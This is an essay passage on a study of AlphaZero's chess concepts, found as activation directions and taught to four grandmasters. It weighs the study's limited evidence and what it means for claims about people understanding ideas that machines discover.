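In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to experts but that experts could learn. AlphaZero had learned chess without human games, so it could have found ideas that no person had used.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They took positions where the program's search had compared several continuations and looked for a sparse direction that separated the activations along the chosen continuation from those along the rejected ones. Sparse autoencoders also treat concepts as directions, but the researchers used the program's choices to decide which directions mattered.

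Most of the directions they found were useless, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, and kept the concept only if this version then chose the stronger program's moves more often in other such positions. The second tested whether the concept was new, and they kept it only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could represent the direction better than activations from human games.

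Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. All four players' scores rose, which would happen one time in sixteen if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance. No comparison group studied positions without the new concepts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable given its strength but makes it hard to distinguish understanding from imitation. They also gave the players moves to study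 without explaining them in words. The players may have learned to use an idea without being able to state it, like the experts whose rules knowledge engineers once struggled to write down.

The study counts against a broad version of Rowan and Doostan's claim, that people can never understand something new that a machine has found. It does not contradict their actual claim about physics. Chess players know the basic principles of their game completely, because people wrote the rules and every sound idea in chess follows from them. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can therefore play out the continuation and see what it achieves. The engineer with an unexplained term in an equation for a river has no complete set of rules to check it against.

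The grandmasters also knew an unusual amount about chess. They could see at once which features of a position were ordinary, so they only had to work out the unfamiliar part. Michie's chess master could make no sense of Quinlan's tree, although every question in it was simple. An amateur who studied AlphaZero's moves would probably have learned much less than the grandmasters did.
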